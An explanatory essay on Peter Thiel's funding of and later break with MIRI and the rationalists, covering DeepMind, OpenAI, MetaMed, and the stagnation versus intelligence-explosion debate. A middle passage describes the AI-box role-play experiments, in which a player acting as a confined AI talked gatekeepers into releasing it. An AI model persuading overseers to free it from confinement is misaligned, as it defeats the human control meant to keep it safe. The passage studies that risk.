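The competitor was OpenAI, which launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Its announcement listed Thiel among the donors, along with Musk, Hoffman, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Jessica Livingston and three organisations. Together they had committed $1 billion, but the announcement gave no individual figures, and OpenAI never received most of the money. OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which would include anything Thiel gave.

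Thiel was connected to OpenAI through Altman. Thiel invested in Altman's first venture fund, Hydrazine Capital, in 2012, and in March 2015 he became a part-time partner at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman then ran. The two were colleagues while Altman and Musk were planning OpenAI, although the plan depended much more on Musk's money and his anger at Google than on Thiel.

Rationalists and effective altruists contributed ideas and staff. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* notes that Altman has credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. In the same 2023 post, Altman also said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, a barbed compliment to someone who had spent two decades warning against building it carelessly. But there is evidence from the time that Altman was reading and talking to people in these communities. In blog posts from early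 2015, he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thanked Karnofsky (then at GiveWell), Muehlhauser (then running MIRI) and Dario Amodei for commenting on drafts.

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led its work on large language models before leaving to co-found Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a frequent writer on LessWrong, joined in 2017. That March, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was sharing a house with Amodei and Christiano. The grant was as much as a third of what the non-profit raised from donors other than Musk, so effective altruists probably gave OpenAI more than Thiel did. But they did not run OpenAI. Brockman had come from the payments company Stripe, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, from Google.

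### MetaMed

Michael Vassar left the presidency of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and started MetaMed that August. The firm sold patients research by a team of doctors and scientists, who would study their medical history, metabolism and genes, read the current literature, and report on what might help. In VentureBeat's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed brings personalized health care to the 1 percent*, Vassar said he wanted to "humiliate" the American medical system into improving, and that he thought people who gathered all the relevant information might gain 10 or 20 years of healthy life.

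The firm's other leaders came from the same community. Tallinn was chairman. Zvi Mowshowitz, the chief executive, had been a champion player of the card game Magic: The Gathering and later became a widely read blogger on AI. *MetaMed*, a LessWrong post, promoted the company as an application of rationalist ideas. According to the post, 85 percent of doctors could not solve simple Bayesian word problems, and one pharmaceutical company had fully replicated only 20.9 percent of the published results it checked.

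Sources usually put Thiel's contribution to MetaMed at $500,000. HealthWorks Collective's *If doctor's opinion isn't enough, MetaMed will sell you team* describes the whole sum as a seed investment from him. But The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) describes a $500,000 round "led by" Thiel. If so, other investors may have supplied some of the money.

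MetaMed's service was too expensive for most patients. In early 2013, when the firm had about 20 people, Vassar expected it to be able to take on more minor medical questions within about three years. It closed in 2015, according to WordDisk's *MetaMed*.

In 2011 Karnofsky suggested that the institute's people prove their insight by selling something harmless. MetaMed came close to testing this, since the institute's former president ran it and its product had nothing to do with AGI. Its failure did not provide the proof Karnofsky was looking for, but most start-ups fail, so one closure is weak evidence about anyone's judgement.

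### Seasteading and the Thiel Fellowship

Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with $500,000 from Thiel. Friedman, then an engineer at Google, is the son of David Friedman, whose book on a society without government was on the Extropians' reading list. He argued that governments are bad partly because it is hard to start a new one. He proposed floating platforms where small groups could try out their own laws, and residents who disliked the results could detach their homes and sail elsewhere. Governments would then have to compete for citizens as companies do for customers.

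Thiel adopted the idea while looking for places beyond the reach of politics. In a 2009 essay he listed three: cyberspace, outer space and the sea. Friedman also wrote for LessWrong, where he complained in a 2010 post that reading the site was a "shiny distraction" for people who wanted to improve their lives, because it rewarded clever discussion more than practice.

The seasteading project has not produced a self-governing community. In January 2017 the Seasteading Institute signed an agreement with French Polynesia to explore a site in a lagoon, but the territory's government let the plan lapse the following year. Thiel had become less enthusiastic about the idea by then. He said in an early 2017 interview that seasteads were not quite feasible from an engineering perspective and still very far off.

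The Thiel Fellowship has had more visible results. Thiel announced it in September 2010, a month after Hassabis's talk at the Summit. It originally offered $100,000 over two years to people under 20 to leave college and work on their own projects. Chris Olah, a fellow in 2012, became a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks and co-founded Anthropic.

Vitalik Buterin became a Thiel Fellow in 2014 and later one of MIRI's largest donors. The case for counting his donations as an indirect gift from Thiel is weak, because Buterin had circulated his design for Ethereum in late 2013, months before the fellowship, and had already attracted collaborators. Thiel's $100,000 made it easier for him to work on Ethereum full time, but his fortune came from its currency.

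### The Effective Altruism Summit and Dialog

Thiel and Tallinn both gave keynote talks at the first Effective Altruism Summit, in the Bay Area in 2013. The movement had been named only two years earlier, and Thiel was the best-known donor to work on AI risk, so the organisers had good reason to want him there whatever he thought of their ethics. His presence is therefore a sign of friendly relations in 2013, but poor evidence that he was ever an effective altruist.

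Thiel and the investor Auren Hoffman founded Dialog in 2006 as a private, off-the-record retreat for people in business, politics and academia. *The Banality of Peter Thiel's Evil* (Lehmann, 2026), a hostile column in *The Nation*, gives the registration fee as $16,000. In June 2026 the Swiss security researcher maia arson crimew found 113 names in the code of Dialog's website and published them. *Wired* separately obtained a list of 222 people who had registered for that August's retreat near Dublin.

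The names include people with very different politics. IBTimes UK's *Peter Thiel's Secret 'Dialog' Society Leak Exposes Elon Musk, Ted Cruz* (2026) mentions Musk and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, as well as the Democratic senator Cory Booker and the writer Ezra Klein. Session titles for the August retreat included "Navigating WWIII" and "Build-a-Cult".

Several people on the list work in AI. Gazetteer SF's *Peter's Friends* (2026), a guide to the list's Bay Area names, includes two senior OpenAI executives, president Brockman and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. None of these press reports identifies anyone as a rationalist or an effective altruist. The closest case is the author and podcaster Sam Harris, who has publicly pledged part of his income to effective charities and has promoted the movement to his listeners. Straight Arrow News' *Peter Thiel's 'Dialog' network was super-secret.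 A data leak changed that* points out that the list does not distinguish members from participants and guests, so even his attendance is uncertain. The leak therefore connects Dialog with OpenAI's management but provides no good evidence that rationalists or effective altruists attend.

### Did this circle launch the AI revolution?

The Millicosm post calls DeepMind's founders the team that would "inaugurate the AI race". Hassabis met Thiel, and DeepMind was founded. Musk then became alarmed about AI and later angry with Google, and he and Altman founded OpenAI, whose ChatGPT made AI a mass product. A strong version of the claim is that each step required the one before it, and that Hassabis would not have met Thiel without Yudkowsky. How far each step depended on the last is a matter of inference.

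Yudkowsky's introduction was probably the easiest part to replace. Hassabis had been planning his approach to Thiel for a year and had secured a speaking slot at a conference that Thiel supported. Without the introduction, he might well have reached Thiel through Legg, through another speaker or by walking up to him.

Thiel's money was much harder to replace in 2010. Mallaby says that Hassabis had "no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. British investors were unlikely to fund him. In the late 1990s, when Hassabis was raising money for his first company, a video-game studio, one London financier gave him too much to drink at lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader.

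Still, Mallaby's judgement is about the offers Hassabis had, and others might have turned up if Thiel had said no. Tallinn was the most plausible alternative. By December 2010 he was matching donations to the Singularity Institute, and he later invested in DeepMind twice. But he belonged to the same circle, so his example suggests that DeepMind needed the circle as a whole more than it needed Thiel. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university, but could not do it there and so had to found a company. Without Thiel, DeepMind would probably have started later or smaller, and it might not have started at all.

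AI researchers did not have so few options for long. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered the three $12 million to join. Hinton then held an auction, in which Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and went to Google. That was almost 20 times what Thiel had paid for nearly half of DeepMind within the previous two years.

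Much of the revolution also came from outside the circle. Neither Thiel nor Yudkowsky had any part in Hinton's work or in the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. DeepMind's most famous achievements came after Founders Fund had sold its stake. Its Go program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and by 2020 one of its systems could accurately predict the shapes of proteins. Mallaby estimates that Google was by then spending nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research, more than 400 times Thiel's first investment.

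The circle had a clearer influence on how people at the leading companies saw themselves. Mallaby found that every early AI laboratory began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. Metz and colleagues find it paradoxical that the people who said they were most worried about AI were among the most determined to build it, and justified this by their belief that they alone could keep it safe. Suleyman saw no contradiction, saying that the aim was to reduce the technology's dangers while getting its benefits, and never to stop or pause development. Yudkowsky's warnings gave ambitious people a reason to build AGI before somebody less careful did, and this may have done more to speed up AI than his introduction of Hassabis to Thiel.

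How much the circle mattered depends on whether a race between companies was coming anyway. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was, in which case the meetings of 2010 and 2012 mainly decided which companies would lead and brought the contest forward by a few years. The LessWrong reviewer disagrees, and argues from Mallaby's own evidence that Musk and Altman set off the race for personal reasons. If so, a handful of acquaintances in and around Thiel's network had a large part in starting it.

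## Why did Thiel turn against the people he had funded?

Thiel says that they changed. By his account, he supported people who wanted to build AGI and make sure it was friendly, but around 2015 he noticed that they had lost interest in building it and had begun to fear it. He says they had gone from transhumanist to Luddite. This is partly true, since the institute became much more pessimistic and eventually campaigned to stop the technology it had set out to create. But it was already worried about dangerous AI years before Thiel first funded it, and he was calling its people Luddites before the campaign began.

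### Thiel's account

Thiel gave his account on 4 November 2022, in a talk called "The End of the Future" at Stanford's *Academic Freedom Conference* (2022). He said he had been "involved peripherally" with some rationalist groups around Berkeley and Oakland, including the Singularity Institute. Its members had believed that AGI would be the most important technology in history and that they had better make it friendly to humans. He said he realised around 2015 that they "didn't seem to be working that hard on the AGI anymore" and that the group had become something like a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert.

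He repeated the story in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a debating society, and this time emphasized speed more. A blog post, *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), transcribes the passage. He said the institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", with a little care needed along the way. Around 2003, he said, people who had misgivings about biotechnology, rockets or nuclear power did not yet have them about AI. When he got back in touch with many of the same people in 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast as before.

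Thiel complains that caution crowded out ambition, not that anyone hid the danger from him. Both versions include the need to make AI friendly. He mentions no particular event in 2015, so the date rests on an impression he described seven years later, though other sources give it some support. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong post, estimates that he had not been active around the community for about a decade, and recollections from within effective altruism put the end of his gifts to MIRI at 2015 or earlier. He did continue to fund Leverage Research, a non-profit that had sponsored the first Effective Altruism Summits.

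### What the institute said it was building

Thiel was right that the institute meant to build AGI, though its stated purpose also included safety. When he made his first gift, its tax forms still gave that purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. In May 2007, the month he pledged $200,000, the institute changed the wording to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

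The institute was also doing some work on building AGI in the late 2000s, so a donor could reasonably have believed that he was paying for that. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had criticised the Extropians' harsher views, became its director of research in September 2007. In July 2008 the institute helped found OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and a Google programme paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer. OpenCog remained central to Goertzel's work at the institute until 2010.

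Thiel had plenty of evidence that the institute was worried about the result. In 2002 Yudkowsky began a series of role-playing games called the AI-box experiments. He played an AI locked inside a computer, and another player, the gatekeeper, decided whether to let it out. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in both games that year, and did so again on 21 August 2005, four months before Thiel's first matching drive. The games were meant to cast doubt on the idea that people could make a superintelligence safe by confining it. Persuading a few volunteers proves little about real machines, but the games do show what worried Yudkowsky. In 2005 the institute also gave presentations on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was co-editing.

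The institute could fairly be called "accelerationist" in 2000, but Yudkowsky says he had abandoned that outlook two years before he met Thiel. The Singularity Summits, social events that drew optimists such as Kurzweil, may explain why Thiel remembers things differently. Reason's *Technology Is at the Center* mentions a first meeting with Thiel at the party that opened the 2007 Summit, held for perhaps 100 people in his San Francisco town house. Someone who knew the institute mainly through these events would have heard much more about the wonders of the future than someone who read its technical papers.

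### How MIRI changed

The institute's stated purpose shifted in stages away from building AI. The statement it used from 2010 to 2012 still began with developing "safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but added the aim of improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology. In 2013 its purpose became ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". MIRI would do research, raise awareness and advise people. Building such an intelligence itself came last on the list, to be done only "as necessary". The new wording allowed that someone else might build it.

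The institute's work changed at about the same time. In November 2012, a month before it sold the Summit, it held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. One of the mathematical problems it then studied was how a machine that designs its own successor could trust it to keep the same goals, when the successor is too clever to predict in detail. Another was how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to such statements and improves them over time.

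None of this produced a working AI. Thiel's remark that the institute did not seem to be working hard on AGI is accurate if he meant writing software, but MIRI regarded the mathematics as the groundwork for any AGI that people could trust. "Burning Man camp" may have fitted the parties, but it is a poor description of an organisation that was holding workshops on mathematical logic.

Two events in 2015 could have sharpened Thiel's impression. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, organised a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI risk to wider attention. In December, OpenAI launched with Thiel among its announced donors, so anyone who wanted to fund AGI could now give money to a laboratory that was openly trying to build it.

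In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research private by default, in case the results helped others build something dangerous. In 2022 it paused most public communication while it reconsidered its strategy, and in 2023 it returned with a new one. That year Nate Soares moved from executive director to president, Malo Bourgon became chief executive, and Yudkowsky publicly called for a halt to advanced AI development. In 2024 MIRI started a technical governance team to work on international policy.

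The largest reversal was over government. Yudkowsky had once distrusted it almost as much as Thiel did, but by 2025 he was asking for an international treaty to stop the race for superintelligence. Politicians have begun to listen. In autumn 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had persuaded the congressman Greg Casar. Mowshowitz also quoted Soares as saying that at least six representatives came to a Washington meeting planned with one, and that they asked questions such as how much time was left.

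The call for a halt fits the word "Luddite" much better than anything MIRI was doing in 2015, at least on AI. But Thiel had already used the word at Stanford and Oxford before that call. Either he saw early where the institute's pessimism would lead, or he was describing a mood that later became a policy.

### "Death with Dignity"

At both talks Thiel's main evidence was Yudkowsky's LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, whose title announced that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. Thiel read out the summary, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI's goals match what people want), "or even try very hard". Since survival was unattainable, Yudkowsky argued, MIRI should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Thiel said at Oxford that the post finally confirmed the suspicion he had formed in 2015. At Stanford he compared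 it to handing out Kool-Aid at the People's Temple, the cult whose leader had more than 900 people killed at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, most of them by poisoned drink.

The post is partly a joke. Yudkowsky published it on April Fools' Day, and in the questions and answers at the end he first agrees that it is a joke, then leaves readers to decide. But his despair was real. Two months later he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives many reasons to expect disaster.

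Yudkowsky recommended nearly the opposite of surrender. He defined "dignity" as something people earn by raising the logarithm of the odds that humanity survives. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity. Raising the probability from 1 to 2 percent earns about one bit, as does raising it from 50 to 67 percent. A tiny improvement in a nearly hopeless situation therefore counts as much as a large one when the chances are even, so there is always something worth doing.

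Yudkowsky also thought that people who can work only if they expect to win will talk themselves into a convenient assumption and then plan for a world that does not exist. Others will do something violent or dishonest because it seems to be the only remaining chance. In his view, someone who aims only to improve the odds can admit how bad they are and keep working. Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the idea that dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up, since that would not improve the odds.

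The Kool-Aid comparison therefore misrepresents the post's advice. Thiel has a better case that the post could hurt morale. Discussing American politics in The Spectator Australia, he used "black pill" to mean a pessimism in which people become nihilistic and give up. A strategy named after a slogan of the assisted-dying movement could easily have that effect on readers who stopped before the part about logarithms.

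His dislike of the post also fits views he expressed in 2015 as the first guest on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. In that interview, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he called Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* "hyperoptimistic" and denied that the future is fixed. He argued that what happens depends on what people do, which conflicts with near-certainty of doom as much as with near-certainty of paradise.

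Rationalists complained that Thiel had not answered them. *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a LessWrong post, found the talk very interesting but objected that he had grossly misquoted a paper by Bostrom and offered no direct argument about AI risk. He had come close to making an argument at Stanford, but it supported the rationalists' side. He said that anyone who believes Darwin or Machiavelli should expect every actor to be self-interested, and so could never know that a superhuman AGI was aligned. He called this a very deep problem that people had avoided for 20 years or so, but it was the subject of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

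### FTX, OpenAI and the Calvinists

The collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, badly damaged effective altruism's reputation. FTX's foundation and related non-profits said they had given away $190 million, and Fortune (2022) reported that the bankruptcy put even donations that groups had already received in doubt. The collapse cannot have prompted Thiel's account, because he spoke at Stanford a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It didn't change his account much either. When he repeated it at Oxford two months later, he was still complaining about despair over AI, not fraud. But in February 2023 the radio host Hugh Hewitt (2023) interviewed him about AI, China and Bankman-Fried in *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines And Xi, The CCP*.

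By late 2023 Thiel was treating the rationalists as a danger to OpenAI. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes a party in Los Angeles in mid-November at which Thiel warned Altman that "Eliezer has programmed half the people in your company". On 17 November OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

The timing makes the warning look prophetic, and it was partly right. Two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. But Thiel was talking about the staff, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, who was back within five days. Some who signed may have shared Yudkowsky's fears and still preferred Altman to the board, or wanted to protect the value of their shares. Even so, if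 Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the staff, it had little effect on how they responded to Altman's removal.

Thiel made his most philosophical criticism on 21 February 2024, in a second conversation with Cowen, recorded in Miami and published as Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024). Cowen asked why he was not a Calvinist. Thiel answered that Calvinists think people are too depraved to reason properly, which would make conversation pointless. Drawing on Thomas Aquinas, he said that medieval thinkers trusted the intellect and doubted the will, and that modern thinkers more or less do the reverse. He placed effective altruists and East Bay rationalists on the modern side, "much closer to Calvinism". He said they claim in public to be rational, but among themselves believe that the mind is "all just spaghetti code" (a programmer's term for tangled software) and that people can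 at best hope to be "a little bit less wrong".

The last phrase is a pun on LessWrong, and the comparison has some truth in it. The Sequences dwell on the ways human thinking fails, and rationalists meet to study them, much as Thiel's imagined Bible group would. But rationalists study bias because they think they can reduce it, whereas a Calvinist thinks people cannot cure their own depravity. Critics also accuse Yudkowsky more often of being too sure of his conclusions than of doubting that anyone can reach one.

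In the same conversation Thiel said that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously". He went further on Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, which *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* excerpts at length. He said that he did not like the effective altruists or the Luddites, but that "this time around they are winning the arguments". He thought a company that promised to build AI ethically was more likely to cut corners than to keep its promise. If the best story Silicon Valley could tell was that people were headed for the glue factory like old horses, he added, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too". But he objected to the remedy of global regulation, which he thought sounded even worse. In September 2025 he gave Yudkowsky as an example of the Antichrist.

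### Did MIRI change, or did Thiel?

Changes at MIRI explain part of the break. It stopped holding the events Thiel attended and stopped trying to build anything, and its leaders lost hope. But Yudkowsky feared a carelessly built superintelligence before he knew Thiel, so these changes do not support the larger claim that MIRI was devoted to progress and then turned against it.

It is harder to show that Thiel changed. According to *Effective Altruism Summit*, a blog post by the charity The Life You Can Save, he argued in his talk at the 2013 summit that the world needed new technologies more than it needed to spread existing ones. In 2022 he was still complaining about the lack of new technology. Reason called him a "self-described libertarian" in the 2000s, and in 2024 he told Cowen that he was "still mostly a libertarian". Karnofsky suspected as early as 2012 that Thiel did not share the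 institute's views. Thiel may never have agreed with it, and for some years the disagreement did neither side any harm. His support for Trump in 2016 came too late to explain a disappointment in 2015, though his politics and his interest in biblical prophecy probably made his later language harsher.

The disagreement mattered more as AI improved. Yudkowsky has held since about 2003 that nobody should build a superintelligence without knowing how to give it good goals. While AGI seemed decades away, acting on this view meant doing research, which Thiel was happy to fund. Once large companies were getting close and the problem remained unsolved, it meant stopping them, which only governments could do. Thiel had wanted faster progress and feared powerful governments all along. On this explanation, both men could keep their basic beliefs and still become enemies.

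The escalation in Thiel's language fits this explanation well. In early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he was making fun of a group he regarded as washed up. A year later he was warning Altman about the group's influence, and by 2025 he was describing its founder in apocalyptic terms. The change in MIRI's work explains why he drifted away around 2015 better than AI's progress does, since AGI still looked distant to most people then.

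Financial self-interest is the remaining possible explanation, but the dates fit it poorly. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* called his prophecies self-serving, since the person he considers evil incarnate always threatens his business interests. Those interests include Palantir, which sells AI software, and Founders Fund, which was among the firms reported to have bought OpenAI shares in 2023. But Founders Fund sold its DeepMind stake in 2014, and Thiel's 2015 pledge to OpenAI was a donation that brought him no shares. He therefore had less money invested in AGI laboratories when he says he became disillusioned than he had two years earlier. The Stanford and Oxford talks also came before the reported OpenAI purchase.

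His statements about AI do not always serve his business interests, either. A speaker at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, quoted him as calling AI "the big eye of Sauron", after the all-seeing villain of *The Lord of the Rings*. On Rogan's programme he suggested that the Chinese government might restrain AI for fear of losing control, which weakens the industry's favourite argument for going faster. In the LessWrong post about the interview, a writer who disagrees with him on much else credited him with making a case against his own investments.

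Like Thiel, Jaan Tallinn gave to the Singularity Institute and held shares in DeepMind. But Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The two men had similar investments but reached opposite conclusions, so investments alone cannot explain Thiel's, though they may have made it more comfortable for him to hold.

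The Thiel Foundation's tax returns may offer better evidence. American private foundations have to list their grants, so the returns should show the year of its last gift to MIRI. A final gift in 2012 or 2013 would point to the sale of the Summit and the turn to mathematics as his reasons for stopping, while gifts continuing well after 2015 would be hard to reconcile with his story. Letters or grant proposals from 2005 to 2007, if any survive, would be more revealing, because they could show what the institute promised him. He has a fair complaint if it promised rapid progress towards AGI, which it did not deliver. But if it told him that it would build nothing until it knew how to make AGI safe, he got roughly what he had agreed to fund.

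## How do the two sides differ on technological progress?

Thiel thinks technology has advanced too slowly for half a century, and that this is the greatest danger the West faces. Many rationalists agree that progress has been too slow in medicine, energy and housing. But they think AI could soon improve so quickly that nobody can control it, and that a single failure could kill everyone.

### The stagnation thesis

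Thiel argued that science and technology are no longer accelerating in *The End of the Future*, an essay published in the conservative magazine *National Review* in October 2011. Liberals and conservatives fight over culture, he wrote, but both assume that the acceleration continues. His simplest evidence was the speed of travel, which had risen for centuries with ships, railways, cars and aeroplanes until the supersonic airliner Concorde stopped flying in 2003. He also found progress in energy disappointing, because oil cost more in 2011, after inflation, than in the crisis of 1979–80, and nuclear power had never become "too cheap to meter", as its promoters promised in 1954.

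Thiel says progress has continued in what he calls the world of bits (software, the internet, phones) but slowed in the world of atoms (energy, transport, industry, medicine). In a 2026 interview, The Harvard Salient's *Peter Thiel on Scientific Stagnation*, he said that "technology" in 1967 would have meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new medicines and better crops as well as computers. The word now usually means only computers, which he takes as a sign of how much progress has narrowed.

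Thiel also argues that if technology were advancing quickly, productivity and pay should be rising quickly too, and they are not. Economic history supports him on productivity. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found that growth in American total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, was only about a third as fast after 1970 as in the previous 50 years.

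His figures on scientists are more striking but less reliable. He told the Salient that universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as they did in the 1920s, so even if science is still advancing as fast as it did then, the average scientist must be 99 percent less productive. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that quantum mechanics, penicillin and their modern counterparts can be measured on a single scale.

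*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a reply to Thiel by an academic at the University of Washington, argues that small improvements and new combinations of older inventions often add up to a transformation, and that consisting of bits does not make the internet and AI trivial. Some of Thiel's examples are also weak. Concorde carried about 100 wealthy passengers at a time, and ordinary people now fly much more often and more cheaply than they did in 1970. In 2011 he thought that, without dramatic breakthroughs, dirtier coal was more likely than solar power to replace oil, but the cost of solar power then fell by more than 80 percent in a decade. The evidence supports a slowdown in progress outside computing, but not a halt.

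Thiel blames the slowdown in technological progress more on culture than on nature. He prefers to think that people became afraid of risk and that science became bureaucratic and over-regulated, rather than that scientists had already made the easy discoveries. He prefers the cultural explanation partly because it is more optimistic, since a society can change its habits. In 2011 he dated the turning point to the summer of 1969, when the Woodstock festival followed the Moon landing by three weeks and, as he put it, "the hippies took over the country".

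His more serious explanation for the fear is what he calls the "dual-use" problem. The atomic bomb made people wonder whether science was a trap. Canada and the United States then gave India reactor technology, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission officially exists to keep American reactors safe, but Thiel says its real job has been to stop the spread of weapons, and that it has approved basically no new designs for almost 50 years. This overstates the case, because the commission has certified several designs, though American utilities have built few of them. The commission's hidden purpose is Thiel's conjecture.

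Thiel believes governments can advance science, citing the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and he conceded in 2011 that free markets may pay for too little basic research. But he complains that governments have forgotten how to do it. He told the Salient that in the 1950s and 1960s the Pentagon's research agency consisted of one person who gave money to 20 great people, and that formal applications and peer review later excluded eccentrics. He also said that only about 2 percent of grants from the National Institutes of Health go to scientists under 40.

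In June 2025 Thiel repeated his stagnation thesis to Ross Douthat, a columnist at *The New York Times*. According to Cannon (2025), in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, he blamed anxiety about growth, which since the 1970s had made people avoid risk and erect regulatory barriers. The Nation (2025) connected the interview with his support for Trump in 2016, a gamble he took because he thought only a radical shake-up could end the stagnation.

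Thiel worries most about the political consequences of stagnation. He argues that when an economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, and voters turn to extreme parties. *Occidentul nu moare de prea multă tehnologie. Ci de prea puțin viitor*, a commentary in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul on an interview he gave in 2026, called this a hypothesis and pointed to other causes of polarisation, such as migration and social media. Thiel was already using apocalyptic imagery for the subject in 2011. His essay that year opened with a biblical passage, quoted in The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*, about a rider on a black horse and the price of wheat in a famine.

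### Definite and indefinite optimism

Thiel expanded the essay into *Zero to One* (2014), a book on start-ups. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Future and Its Enemies*, the book draws heavily on notes his student Blake Masters took at Stanford. It classifies people by whether they expect the future to be better and whether they have a plan for it. A definite optimist expects improvement and works on a particular project to bring it about, as the Apollo programme's engineers did. An indefinite optimist also expects improvement but does not know what form it will take, and so collects qualifications, diversifies investments and keeps every option open.

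In Thiel's account, Americans were definite optimists until the 1960s and have been indefinite optimists since about 1982. He sees modern Europe as indefinitely pessimistic, because its people expect decline and have no plan, and China as definitely pessimistic, because its leaders copy what works elsewhere while preparing for hard times.

Yudkowsky fits none of these national types. At 20 he was a definite optimist with a plan to build a superintelligence. He is now a pessimist with an equally definite plan for an international treaty to stop anyone from building one. Thiel may find his habit of expressing the future as a probability alien. In his chapter on planning, "You Are Not a Lottery Ticket", Thiel argued that people who treat the future as a matter of chance give up trying to shape it. When Tyler Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler in 2015 which number would show that the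 stagnation was over, he rejected the premise of the question. Rationalists see no conflict between estimating the odds of an outcome and trying to change it, since a surgeon who gives an operation a 30 percent chance of success still has every reason to operate well.

*Zero to One* ends by discussing four possible futures for humanity that Bostrom had described: repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau, extinction, and a take-off into something far more advanced. Thiel argued that a plateau could not last, because without new technology, competition for scarce resources would lead to conflict, and a world war with modern weapons could cause extinction. He therefore accepted that extinction was possible, but expected it to come from too little technology. Thiel, who had by then given money to the Singularity Institute for years, also wrote that people need not worry about computers replacing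 them until the 22nd century, and that vague fears about the distant future should not get in the way of definite plans.

### The intelligence explosion

Most rationalists expect the take-off to come from AI that improves AI. Good's argument of 1965 gives the basic idea, and Bostrom made it more exact in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the effort going into making a system more intelligent, which he called optimisation power, by the difficulty of the next improvement, which he called recalcitrance. The result is the rate at which intelligence rises. While people do the research, the effort grows slowly. Once AI does most of it, the effort grows with the AI's own ability, *I*, and the outcome depends on what happens to the difficulty:

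- If the difficulty stays the same, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals.
- If the difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, it cancels the extra effort. Intelligence grows at a constant rate, and there is no explosion.
- If the difficulty falls as *I* rises, in proportion to 1/*I*, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*². The formula then reaches infinity in a finite time. Physical limits would stop a real system before that, but perhaps only after it had far surpassed people.

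The research on stagnation bears on which case is most likely. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip design is regulated less strictly than nuclear power, so this result favours the natural explanation of stagnation over Thiel's cultural one. It also counts against the fastest kind of explosion, because it means recalcitrance has risen. But chip density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring more researchers, and a company that could make thousands of copies of its best AI researcher could expand its research workforce much faster.

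If Thiel is right about culture, an intelligence explosion becomes easier in software and harder in the physical world. Building permits and career worries wouldn't slow software that designs better software, but regulators would still have to approve any reactor or drug it designed. An AI could therefore become extremely capable while the physical world changed slowly, at least for as long as the AI depended on people's permission.

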